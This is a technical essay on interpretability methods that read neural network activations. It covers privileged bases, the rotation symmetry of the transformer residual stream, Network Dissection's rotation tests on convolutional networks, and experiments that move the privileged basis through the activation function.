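# Hidden basis assumptions in methods that read neural network activations

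## What a method takes for granted when it reads single units

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers for the next layer. Researchers treat this list as a vector and call it an activation. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute, gets much of its evidence from activations. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the vectors and looks for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a wheel in a photograph or the past tense in a sentence. Researchers usually assume that a feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activation reaches further along that direction when the feature is stronger. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defend this assumption on empirical and theoretical grounds but grant that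 it is far from trivial.

An activation also has coordinates, which are the separate entries in the list of numbers that the model's code stores. Many methods read these one at a time. The researcher picks a single coordinate, or unit, collects the inputs that make it large, and describes it based on those inputs. The results are easy to inspect and count, but they depend on the coordinate axes lining up with the features. Methods that work with whole vectors can do without this assumption. Whether the axes line up depends on the network's architecture, the training algorithm, and how many features share the units.

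### The access view

A method will run on a new kind of network only if the user can meet its access requirement. Depending on the method, the user must supply one or more of the following: the model's outputs, its activations, its gradients (how the output changes as internal values change), its weights, or the means to retrain it. An activation-level method requires only recorded activations, which every neural network produces, so it can run on almost any network. However, meeting the access requirement does not guarantee that a method carries over to a new model.

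Some interpretability tools work across different kinds of neural network. *TDHook* (2025) describes a library that works with any model written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework for neural networks, and gives the user one interface for reading and overwriting internal values. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tests transfer directly by applying tools developed for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, to recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and carry a compressed state forward. The tools largely worked "out-of-the-box", with results similar but not identical to those on transformers.

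These tools, however, all work with vectors and directions. They used a network's internal representations to predict its later outputs, to steer its behaviour, or to probe what it represents about the world. The paper left circuit-based tools, which trace a computation through specific components, for future work. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), makes a similar distinction between the aims of interpretability research, which are largely independent of architecture, and its classic methods, which concentrate on transformers. It adds that circuit formulations made for transformers do not transfer directly to convolutional image networks, even though circuit analysis began there. The good record of activation-level methods comes mostly from methods that do not interpret single units.

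### Two units and a rotation

A layer with two units is enough to show how the two kinds of method differ. If the feature "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "car" lies along (0, 1), then unit 1 measures cat, unit 2 measures car, and reading the units one by one identifies both features correctly.

Suppose every activation is rotated by 45 degrees. A rotation is an orthogonal change of basis, written $Q$, with $Q^\top Q = I$, and it preserves all lengths and angles. "Cat" moves to (0.71, 0.71) and "car" to (−0.71, 0.71), so unit 1 now measures cat minus car and unit 2 measures cat plus car, each scaled by 0.71. Elhage, Hume and colleagues use the same two words to explain what a feature is. They treat cat and car as features and say that cat+car and cat−car, the two quantities the rotated units measure, look like mixtures of features.

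A linear probe fares differently. A probe is a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights that a researcher fits to labelled examples. The probe for "cat" has weights (1, 0) and scores 1 on a cat and 0 on a car. Rotate the weights along with the data and they become (0.71, 0.71). The score on a cat is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and on a car −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, the same as before. This holds for any weights $w$ and any activation $x$, because

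$$(Qw)^\top (Qx) = w^\top Q^\top Q\, x = w^\top x .$$

A researcher who trains a new probe on the rotated activations will get the correspondingly rotated weights without needing to know the rotation, as long as any penalty on the weights depends only on their overall length. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values would make the result depend on the choice of coordinates. Reading individual units requires the same access to the activations as training a probe, but a rotation ruins the unit-by-unit reading even though it doesn't change the retrained probe's predictions.

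A different description may fit the rotated layer simply because the rotation has produced a different network. Whether it has depends on the next operation. If that operation is multiplication by a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by $Q^\top$ cancels the rotation and keeps the network's behaviour exactly as it was. The cancellation fails if the next operation is an element-wise nonlinearity. The most common one, ReLU, replaces each negative coordinate with zero and leaves positive ones alone. None of the original vectors in the table has negative entries, so ReLU does not change them, but it does change some of the rotated ones.

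| Input | Original activation | After rotation | After rotation, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| Cat and car together | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Car at double strength | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

In the last two rows, two inputs that the original layer kept apart now produce the same vector, and no choice of later weights can separate them. ReLU treats the coordinate axes differently from every other set of axes, so a network that applies it cannot move its features to a new set of axes without changing what it computes.

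In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked which invertible matrices $A$ have a partner $B$ such that $\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x)$ for every $x$, given a nonlinearity $\sigma$. These are the changes before the nonlinearity that later weights can undo. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only a permutation of the coordinates combined with positive rescaling does, and with a sigmoid, only a permutation. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives a similar result for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, where at most permutations and diagonal scalings qualify. Godfrey and colleagues also proved that the matrices that qualify for ReLU are exactly those that map the set of positive coordinate axes onto itself. One can therefore recover the axes from the nonlinearity alone.

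They tested this in practice on a five-layer convolutional network that classified small photographs with about 87 percent accuracy. Just before one of its ReLU layers, they inserted either a random permutation with rescaling or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The later layers compensated for the permutation and rescaling much better than for the rotation.

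### Privileged bases

Axes that matter in this way are usually called a privileged basis, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In that paper, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call a basis privileged when some aspect of a model's architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. They then sort a transformer's internal vectors by whether each has a privileged basis.

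A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, using attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes queries, keys and values. It compares queries with keys to set how much each token draws on each earlier one (the attention pattern), then moves values between tokens using those weights. MLP layers expand the residual stream into a longer vector, apply an element-wise nonlinearity and project the result back down. A final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

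| Activation | What one coordinate holds | Privileged basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Whether the token is a particular vocabulary entry | Yes |
| Logits | The score of one vocabulary entry | Yes |
| Attention pattern | The weight on one token position | Yes |
| MLP activations | One neuron, after the nonlinearity | Yes |
| Residual stream | One entry of the running vector | No |
| Queries, keys and values | One entry of a vector inside an attention head | No |
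| Outputs of attention heads and MLP layers | One entry of a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream | No |

The 2021 paper concludes from this that "some types of interpretability only make sense for activations with a privileged basis." Its example is looking at the "neurons" of the residual stream or of keys, queries and values, which lack such a basis. Elhage and colleagues do not rule out studying these vectors, and they point to the large literature on word embeddings, which finds meaningful directions without relying on individual coordinates. Strictly speaking, a neuron is a coordinate taken just after an element-wise nonlinearity, so an entry of the residual stream is not a neuron.

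*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that adding a nonlinearity to a hidden layer can give its individual units meaning. The paper first considers a tiny network that compresses a list of features $x$ into a smaller hidden layer and reconstructs it as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Replacing $W$ with $OW$, for any rotation $O$, gives an identical model because $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$, so the individual hidden units have no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network on the same data, with ten features and five hidden neurons. They trained a thousand copies at each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was present in at least about half of the inputs, every neuron in the best model represented exactly one feature.

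That is the favourable case. When the features became rarer, individual neurons began to respond to several of them because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The toy model's creators also point out that its hidden ReLU does nothing useful and only restricts how the network can encode features. Still, the experiment shows that a privileged basis encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will, so one has to check each network.

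### Why one can rotate the residual stream

The table puts the residual stream among the activations without a privileged basis. The reason is a symmetry, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector for one token and $Q$ any rotation of the same dimension. Write a layer as $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream, $W_{\text{out}}$ writes to it, and $\sigma$ stands for whatever happens in between. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the new weights in this notation:

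$$\widetilde{W}_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}Q^\top, \qquad \widetilde{W}_{\text{out}} = Q\,W_{\text{out}} .$$

The embedding matrix, which turns a token into its first residual-stream vector, counts as a writing matrix, and the final matrix that produces the logits counts as a reading matrix. If we ignore normalisation for now, the modified network runs as follows.

1. The embedding writes $Qx$ where it used to write $x$.
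2. The first layer reads $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$. The rotation has cancelled, and the layer's internal values are the same as before, number for number.
3. The nonlinearity therefore produces the same output as before, $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$.
4. The layer writes $Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, the old result in rotated form.
5. Addition gives $Qx + Qy = Q(x+y)$, where $y$ is the old result. The stream is again the old stream in rotated form, and the next layer starts from where step 2 did.
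6. At the end the final matrix reads the stream, the rotation cancels once more, and the logits do not change.

The two networks give the same output on every input, but every coordinate of the residual stream differs between them. If coordinate 300 had a clear meaning in one network, that meaning is spread over hundreds of coordinates in the other, and we can't tell from their behaviour which network is the natural one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), on detecting whether two models were trained independently, treats this as a practical problem, since a rotated copy of a model gives the same outputs and can easily go undetected.

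Steps 2 and 3 also show that the MLP neurons keep their axes because the rotation never reaches them. Attention heads have a separate freedom of the same kind. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that rotating queries and keys together preserves their dot products, and therefore the attention pattern. Rotating the values also leaves the head's output unchanged if its output matrix is rotated to compensate. With rotary position embeddings, not every rotation of the queries and keys preserves the attention pattern, because the embeddings turn fixed pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position.

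The same $Q$ must apply throughout the network, because the layers all add into one vector and a layer that wrote in a different basis would corrupt the sum. *ARO* (2026) therefore describes the symmetry as a coupling across the whole network, from the embeddings to the output head. This still leaves a lot of freedom. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, a single-author preprint, van Nierop (2024) counted about 1.47 million redundant dimensions among the 117 million parameters of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most of these come from the attention heads. By his formula, the shared rotation of the 768-coordinate residual stream accounts for ½ × 767 × 766 of them, or about 294,000.

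Real transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it, and this is where the argument needs care. The simpler scheme, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so

$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qx) = \frac{Qx}{\text{rms}(Qx)} = \frac{Qx}{\text{rms}(x)} = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(x),$$

and the derivation goes through as before. It no longer goes through for arbitrary invertible matrices, which do change lengths. *DOTResize* (2025), on merging units to shrink language models, needs an extra matrix decomposition to get around precisely that obstacle.

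Most implementations also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain after normalising. These gains depend on the basis, because stretching coordinate 5 and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Folding the gains into the next weights removes this dependence. If $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}\Gamma$ and setting the gains to 1 leaves the network's computation unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024), a scheme for running language models at four-bit precision, does this before applying any rotations.

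LayerNorm, the older scheme, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the component of $x$ along the vector of all ones, a fixed direction that an arbitrary rotation would move. Van Nierop keeps LayerNorm as it is and allows only rotations that leave the all-ones vector in place, so there is one fewer dimension to rotate. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) instead build the subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices, so that the stream has mean zero from the start and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. They prove that any rotation is then allowed, and use this to rotate the signals between layers onto their principal components and delete the coordinates for the smallest ones. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, they removed up to 25 percent of the parameters and kept 99 percent of the original performance on tasks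 without further training.

The symmetry also holds in a trained network. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a transformer whose normalisation had one learned scale instead of a gain per coordinate, then randomly rotated all its weights. The average test loss rose very slightly from a baseline of about 3.02, by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

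The derivation proves less about a trained network than the phrase "no privileged basis" suggests. It shows that many sets of weights compute the same function, and that the architecture gives no reason to prefer one of them. But training still produces one particular set, and the result need not be random. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists things that can fix the basis, including per-coordinate gains and a final matrix that the experimenter keeps frozen, so that it cannot absorb the rotation. Folding the gains into other weights afterwards gives an equivalent network, but the gains were still attached to particular coordinates during training. Some residual-stream coordinates do take values far larger than the rest, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute to the Adam optimiser. The 2021 definition covers only architecture, so a broader one has to include anything in the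 model or its training that favours certain axes.

### Convolutional networks

In convolutional networks, the standard image models before transformers, a unit is usually a channel, which is one learned pattern detector applied at every position in the image. Classic designs apply an element-wise nonlinearity after nearly every layer, so rotating the activations there would generally change what the network computes.

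The interesting comparison is with ResNets, convolutional networks that also have a running vector to which blocks of layers add their results. On paper this looks like the residual stream of a transformer. In the standard design, however, the network applies ReLU after each addition:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \text{ReLU}\big(x + F(x)\big).$$

If we replace $x$ by $Qx$ and adjust the weights as before, the sum becomes $Q(x + F(x))$. The argument fails at the next step, because ReLU does not commute with a general rotation. Other ResNets apply the nonlinearity when a block reads from the running vector, which has the same effect. Elhage and colleagues make this point in a footnote to the 2021 paper, where they call the fully linear residual stream very unusual among neural network architectures. The only symmetries left in ResNets are reordering the channels and rescaling them by positive factors,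 and neither hides what a single channel responds to.

The architecture may favour the coordinates of one image model and not those of another, even when both do the same job on the same photographs, so the difference between images and text does not explain this. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the same shared rotation to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The patch embedding absorbs the rotation and the classification head undoes it. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that studying individual neurons is theoretically justified only for layers with certain activation functions, and their rotation tests on image networks fit that conclusion.

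### The rotated control

A simple way to check any unit-level finding is to multiply every recorded activation by the same random rotation and repeat the analysis with everything else held fixed. This check is a rotated control, and it needs only the activations that the method already uses. A random rotation is easy to make. Godfrey and colleagues fill a square matrix with normally distributed random numbers and orthonormalise it.

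Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used a random rotation to test their own statistic. They treated the coordinates of a single token's activation as samples from a distribution and computed the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the distribution's tails are. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian, whose kurtosis is 3. In a trained transformer, the average over many tokens was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations. The rotation preserved all the information in the vectors, so the excess had to come from the original axes.

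For interpretability, finding no difference between the original and rotated units can be more instructive than finding one. Suppose a researcher finds convincing descriptions for 40 percent of the units in a layer, and for 40 percent of the rotated units as well. The descriptions may still be true of the inputs that produced them, but they give no evidence that the model's own coordinates are special. This could well happen, since people are good at seeing themes in examples, and Godfrey and colleagues cite earlier work in which many different projections of hidden activations seemed semantically coherent.

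The rotation control is uninformative for methods that ignore rotation by construction. A refitted probe gives the same result after rotation, and so do the common measures that compare two networks through the angles and distances between their activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) classifies such measures by the transformations they ignore. A large gap between original and rotated units also does not establish that each unit represents one feature. A few coordinates with extreme values could produce a gap in kurtosis, regardless of the values of the other coordinates.

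## Network Dissection and the units of convolutional networks

Before transformers existed, image researchers were interpreting single units by looking at the images that activated them most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that this practice implicitly treats the units as a "distinguished basis", which is close to what later authors call a privileged basis. They tested the assumption by replacing the unit with a random direction.

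Let $\phi(x)$ be a layer's activation for the image $x$, and let $e_i$ be the axis of unit $i$. Researchers read unit $i$ by searching held-out images for those with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$. Szegedy and colleagues repeated the search with random directions $v$ in place of $e_i$. They used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an early convolutional network that classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

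The random directions looked as meaningful as the units. The top digits for one MNIST unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The same was true of the photographs for AlexNet. After judging rows of these pictures by eye, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning probably belongs to the space as a whole.

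### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Four years later, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues) replaced the viewer's judgement with a score. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the work at greater length, with further experiments.

The score requires images in which people have already labelled the concepts. The group merged five labelled datasets into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled as cat, leg and black. Scoring unit $k$ (a channel, in a convolutional layer) then takes four steps.

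1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$, which holds its value at each position in the image.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation and keep the region where the value reaches $T_k$. This region is the mask $M_k(x)$.
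4. Compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the region that people labelled with concept $c$, using the ratio of intersection to union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. A unit counts as a detector for $c$ if its score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, it counts as a detector only for the one with the highest score. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer.

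A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, because a mask and a labelled region of equal size pass when about 8 percent of each overlaps the other. Many units score far higher, and one train detector in ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, scored 0.293. Changing the cut-off changes the counts, but according to Bau and colleagues the ranking of networks stays the same. The 0.5 percent threshold affects which labels units receive. With a looser threshold, a unit selective for horses and another selective for paintings both match "brown" best.

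Raters mostly agreed with the automatic labels in the higher layers. They looked at the top image patches for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and judged whether a given phrase described them. In conv5, the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91 percent of phrases that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. "Network Dissection" attributes the 37 percent to Broden's limited stock of simple colours and textures.

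Bau and colleagues write that the method "can be applied to any CNN using a forward pass", without training or backpropagation. This is correct about the access required, since the user needs activations and a labelled set of images. They ran the method on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, and on DenseNet in the longer paper, and found detectors in all of them. Networks trained to recognise scenes developed units that detect lamps and cars, although their training labels named only the scenes.

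The scoring rules still build in the assumption that one unit carries one concept. The method gives each unit only its best label, so a unit that responds to two unrelated things counts as a detector for just one of them. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. The method also does not detect concepts spread over a group of units, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, or concepts missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room.

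### The rotation test

The group considered two explanations for interpretable units, only one of which makes the axes special. Concepts may appear in most directions of activation space, in which case the axes show them only because any direction would. Or interpretable directions may be rare, and training finds a special basis that lines concepts up with units. The group called the first explanation the default because of the 2013 result.

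If most directions are interpretable, rotating the activations should change which concepts appear but not how many. Network Dissection tested this prediction on the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset of scene photographs, by multiplying the 256 values at each position by a random rotation $Q$. Each rotated unit is a weighted sum of all 256 original units. The squared weights add up to one, so a typical weight has a magnitude of about 1/16, and no original unit is likely to dominate.

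The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors than the original. The group also tried partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and the count fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a larger scene dataset, and both lost detectors. The Places365 network lost more, but it also started with more. The group writes on its project page for *Network Dissection* that interpretability "is not isotropic in representation space", meaning that it depends on direction.

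About a fifth of the count remains after a full rotation, so random directions sometimes match labelled concepts, but much less often than the network's own axes do.

Rotating the activations loses no information, since a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training could find such a solution. They froze an AlexNet trained on Places365 up to pool5, the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the three remaining layers from fresh weights. Accuracy was 50.3 percent before retraining, 51.9 percent after retraining on the original activations, and 51.7 percent after retraining on rotated ones, so a layer can lose most of its interpretable units and still be just as useful to the layers above it.

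### Top images against whole datasets

Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between units and random directions, but Bau and colleagues measured a large one on a version of the same architecture. The results disagree mainly because the two groups looked at different things.

Similar images tend to produce similar activations, so the top ten images along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other, and a viewer will usually find something they share. Looking at these images reveals little about the many others that excite the direction somewhat less, or about images that contain the same thing but don't excite it at all. The overlap score counts both kinds of error, because the union includes any area where the mask extends outside the labelled region and any part of that region the mask misses.

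Zhou and colleagues found an example of this in their own rotated network. For the concept "head", the top images of the best rotated unit looked highly consistent, yet the unit overlapped with the concept less across the whole dataset than the best original unit did. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that their own analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs. Their observation that random directions have coherent top images is probably right, but it does not follow that the natural basis is no better.

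The drop would show a preference for the original axes even if Broden's vocabulary explained all of it. Broden lists only concepts that people have named, so a rotated unit might respond consistently to something without a name and get no credit. But the original units are scored against the same list, so the vocabulary could explain the whole drop only if the original axes aligned with nameable concepts more than with unnameable ones. The size of the drop is less certain than its existence, because the count includes each concept only once, even when several rotated units match it.

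### Batch normalisation and a missing ReLU

Some training conditions also changed the number of detectors. Retraining the scene-recognition AlexNet three times from different random weights gave similar counts. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training to a standard mean and spread, markedly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 percent against 50.0).

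Bau and colleagues guessed that batch normalisation may let the network rotate its axes more easily during training, because it "whitens" the activations, in their word, which evens out the scales of different directions. The result would then resemble their random rotation. They did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Batch normalisation usually treats each channel separately, so it does not itself rotate anything, and the ReLU that follows still acts on each channel. ResNets also use batch normalisation throughout, and they had the most unique detectors of all the networks compared. This is weak evidence, because the final layer of ResNet-152 has about 2,000 units, compared with AlexNet's 256, and Zhou and colleagues concede that their count may favour large networks.

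A more direct test is to remove the ReLU after each addition in a standard ResNet, since this ReLU prevents a rotation from cancelling. Godfrey and colleagues ran Network Dissection on rotated activations from a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with those ReLUs removed, and ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network that also has no activation function after the addition. Rotation did not lower the fraction of interpretable units in the last two networks, so their single channels were no more interpretable than random mixtures of channels.

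This limits the claim that the method applies to any convolutional network. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and a forward pass supplies everything Network Dissection requires, but its channel labels fail the rotated control. The activation function is the obvious explanation because ResNet-50 and its modified version have nearly the same design, though the experiment covers only three networks.

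### When training can undo a rotation

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) used a procedure that seems almost the same as the AlexNet retraining experiment but obtained the opposite result. AlexNet recovered its accuracy when it was retrained after its activations were rotated, which might suggest that the network does not depend on its particular axes.

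They trained a small convolutional network to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then multiplied the first layer's values by a random rotation, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They did the same to each later layer in turn, keeping the earlier ones rotated and frozen. Accuracy fell significantly despite the retraining, and the drop grew with depth. It was about as large as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer also raised the error significantly, again more so in deeper layers.

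The two experiments differ in where the rotation goes. Brown and colleagues applied it before the nonlinearity, and Zhou and colleagues applied it after.

| | AlexNet retraining | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the rotation | After ReLU and pooling | Before the nonlinearity |
| Next operation | Multiplication by trainable weights | The element-wise nonlinearity |
| Can later weights cancel the rotation exactly? | Yes | No |
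| Result after retraining | 51.7 percent, against 51.9 without rotation | Large loss, similar to random features |

In AlexNet the rotated vector goes straight into a fully connected layer, whose weights can absorb the rotation. A perfect solution therefore exists, and the small gap between 51.7 and 51.9 percent shows that training found one about as good. Such a solution exists in principle for a rotation of any layer that feeds into a weight matrix, and the result is not evidence about whether the axes mattered to the layers below.

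In the CIFAR-10 network, the rotated values pass through a ReLU before they reach the later weights, which cannot recover the values that the ReLU sets to zero. The original network also discards negative values, but training had adjusted its weights so that this did little harm. After a rotation, the ReLU discards an arbitrary selection of values. Godfrey and colleagues had found the year before that later layers worked poorly after such a rotation. Davis Brown worked on both papers, so the two results are not fully independent.

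Brown and colleagues conclude that the directions of individual neurons are significant. This is true of the network's computation, but their experiment did not test whether individual neurons mean anything to people. A network could depend heavily on its axes even if every axis mixed unrelated features. Only the overlap scores connect the axes with human concepts.

### Whether two networks share the same axes

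If the second explanation is right and training converges on a special basis, one might expect it to find the same basis every time. Each unit in one network would then have a counterpart in another, though the order of the units would differ because nothing in the architecture fixes it. Brown and colleagues also tested this prediction.

They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. For a layer with activations $X^1$ in one network and $X^2$ in the other, they searched for the one-to-one pairing $p$ of neurons that maximises

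$$\sum_i \text{Cov}\big(X^1_i,\, X^2_{p(i)}\big).$$

They call the maximum the permutation correlation. A value near 1 would mean that the two networks have the same neurons in a different order. (The later soft matching distance relaxes the strict one-to-one pairing.)

The values stayed far from 1 and hardly changed as Brown and colleagues widened a ResNet-20 by a factor of up to 32, although the two bases would have to match in an infinitely wide network. At every width except the narrowest, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones, so training seems to spread the networks over many different sets of axes.

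This went against earlier work, which had suggested that wide networks converge on the same neurons. Researchers had paired up the neurons of two networks, averaged the weights, and found that the averaged network performed better as width grew. Brown and colleagues found that the average also improves with width without this pairing, and that even averaging a trained network with a random one does less damage at larger widths. Their explanation is that wide networks tolerate noise better, so the second network's weights do less harm whether or not its neurons match.

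Two networks' axes align more closely when the networks share a few early layers. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights, the permutation correlation rose significantly. This held for ConvNeXt models on CIFAR-10 and for vision transformers on ImageNet. They had suspected that the residual connections were responsible, since these carry the early layers' output forward through the whole network. But a ResNet-20 without the ReLUs that normally follow its additions gave largely the same results as a standard one, so a fully linear running vector does not seem to be the cause.

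Together with the Network Dissection results, this means the number of interpretable units is more stable than their identity. Retrained AlexNets had similar numbers of detectors, while the networks Brown and colleagues compared did not have the same neurons. The comparison is loose because the architectures and datasets differ. Still, we can't use a label for unit 138 in one network to infer what unit 138 does in the next training run, and the new network may have no unit with quite the same role. This is a minor inconvenience for Network Dissection, since one can run it again on each network.

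### Moving the privileged basis

The rotation tests compare a trained network's own axes with random ones, but they don't show what made the network's axes special. Networks normally store activations in the standard basis and apply the activation function along that same basis, so either choice could be responsible. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) separated the two by building an activation function that works along different axes.

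The ordinary tanh function squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. Given any orthonormal basis $\hat b_1, \dots, \hat b_n$, one can squash the components along that basis instead:

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh(x \cdot \hat b_i)\, \hat b_i .$$

This is the usual tanh when the basis is the standard axes, but when the basis is rotated, the privileged directions no longer line up with the stored coordinates. Bird used a more general version that also allows more or fewer directions than dimensions. If features follow the stored coordinates, the rotation should make no difference to where activations gather, whereas if they follow the activation function, activations should gather around the rotated directions.

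To see where they gather, Bird takes two of the privileged directions and turns a "spotlight" through the plane they span. At each angle $\theta$ the method measures the share of activations that fall inside a cone around the current direction:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\big|\{d \in D : \hat d \cdot R(\theta)\,\hat b \ge \epsilon\}\big|}{|D|}.$$

$D$ is the set of recorded activations, $\hat d$ is an activation scaled to length one, $R(\theta)$ is a rotation within the plane and $\hat b$ is the starting direction. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, the cone reaches about 26 degrees to each side. $f$ peaks each time the cone passes a privileged direction if activations cluster around those directions, and halfway between them if activations cluster there instead. Bird repeats this for every pair of directions.

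The networks were small, fully connected autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. Bird trained them on MNIST and CIFAR and examined the short vector in the middle, which had 10 or 24 entries in the models he shows. To remove other influences that might favour certain axes, he left out normalisation and trained by gradient descent with momentum, because most adaptive optimisers treat the standard axes specially. He chose reconstruction over classification because class labels impose axes on the output. In the smaller models no activation function came before the middle layer, so squashing could not have directly shaped the activations recorded there.

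Before training, $f$ was low and showed no clear pattern, but after training it peaked at the privileged directions. When Bird rotated the spotlight through planes of the standard basis or of a random basis in a trained network, $f$ did not oscillate, apart from one small peak that he judged insignificant. In these networks, the activations aligned with directions set by the activation function rather than with the stored coordinates. A researcher who read the stored coordinates one at a time, as Network Dissection does, would have measured along the wrong axes.

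The alignment varied between pairs of directions, with large peaks for some and almost none for many. A few networks showed a signal only with a much wider cone. When Bird used one more direction than there were dimensions, spread as evenly as possible, activations lay between the privileged directions in the smaller networks and along them in the larger ones. With many more directions than dimensions, either could happen. The axes still organise activations that lie between them, but reading one axis at a time would be a poor way to interpret those activations.

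Bird also reports some single directions that seem to track a recognisable property, such as the presence of sky and water, or of eyes. He picked these by hand and interpreted them from how their responses varied across the image classes. He calls the results preliminary and suggests Broden as a better test. As evidence of what the directions mean, these results are closer to the rows of pictures from 2013 than to an overlap score.

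The spotlight experiments changed the direction of the privileged basis but always kept one. In a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), he compared ordinary tanh with a version that has no preferred directions at all:

$$f_{\text{iso}}(x) = \tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

This function shortens a vector according to its length and keeps its direction, so it commutes with every rotation. It agrees exactly with ordinary tanh along the coordinate axes, where both turn (1.41, 0) into (0.89, 0). The vector (1, 1) has the same length, but ordinary tanh shortens it to 1.08, while the isotropic version again shortens it to 0.89. Ordinary tanh therefore shortens a vector by an amount that depends on its direction, and the experiment varies only this dependence.

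In autoencoders with ordinary tanh, activations tended to form separate clusters arranged around the axes. Activations tended to stay spread out with the isotropic version. Bird found the same contrast with variants of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, as ReLU does. His preliminary results also linked the clustering to higher reconstruction error. If that holds up in larger networks, the axis alignment that makes units readable would reduce performance.

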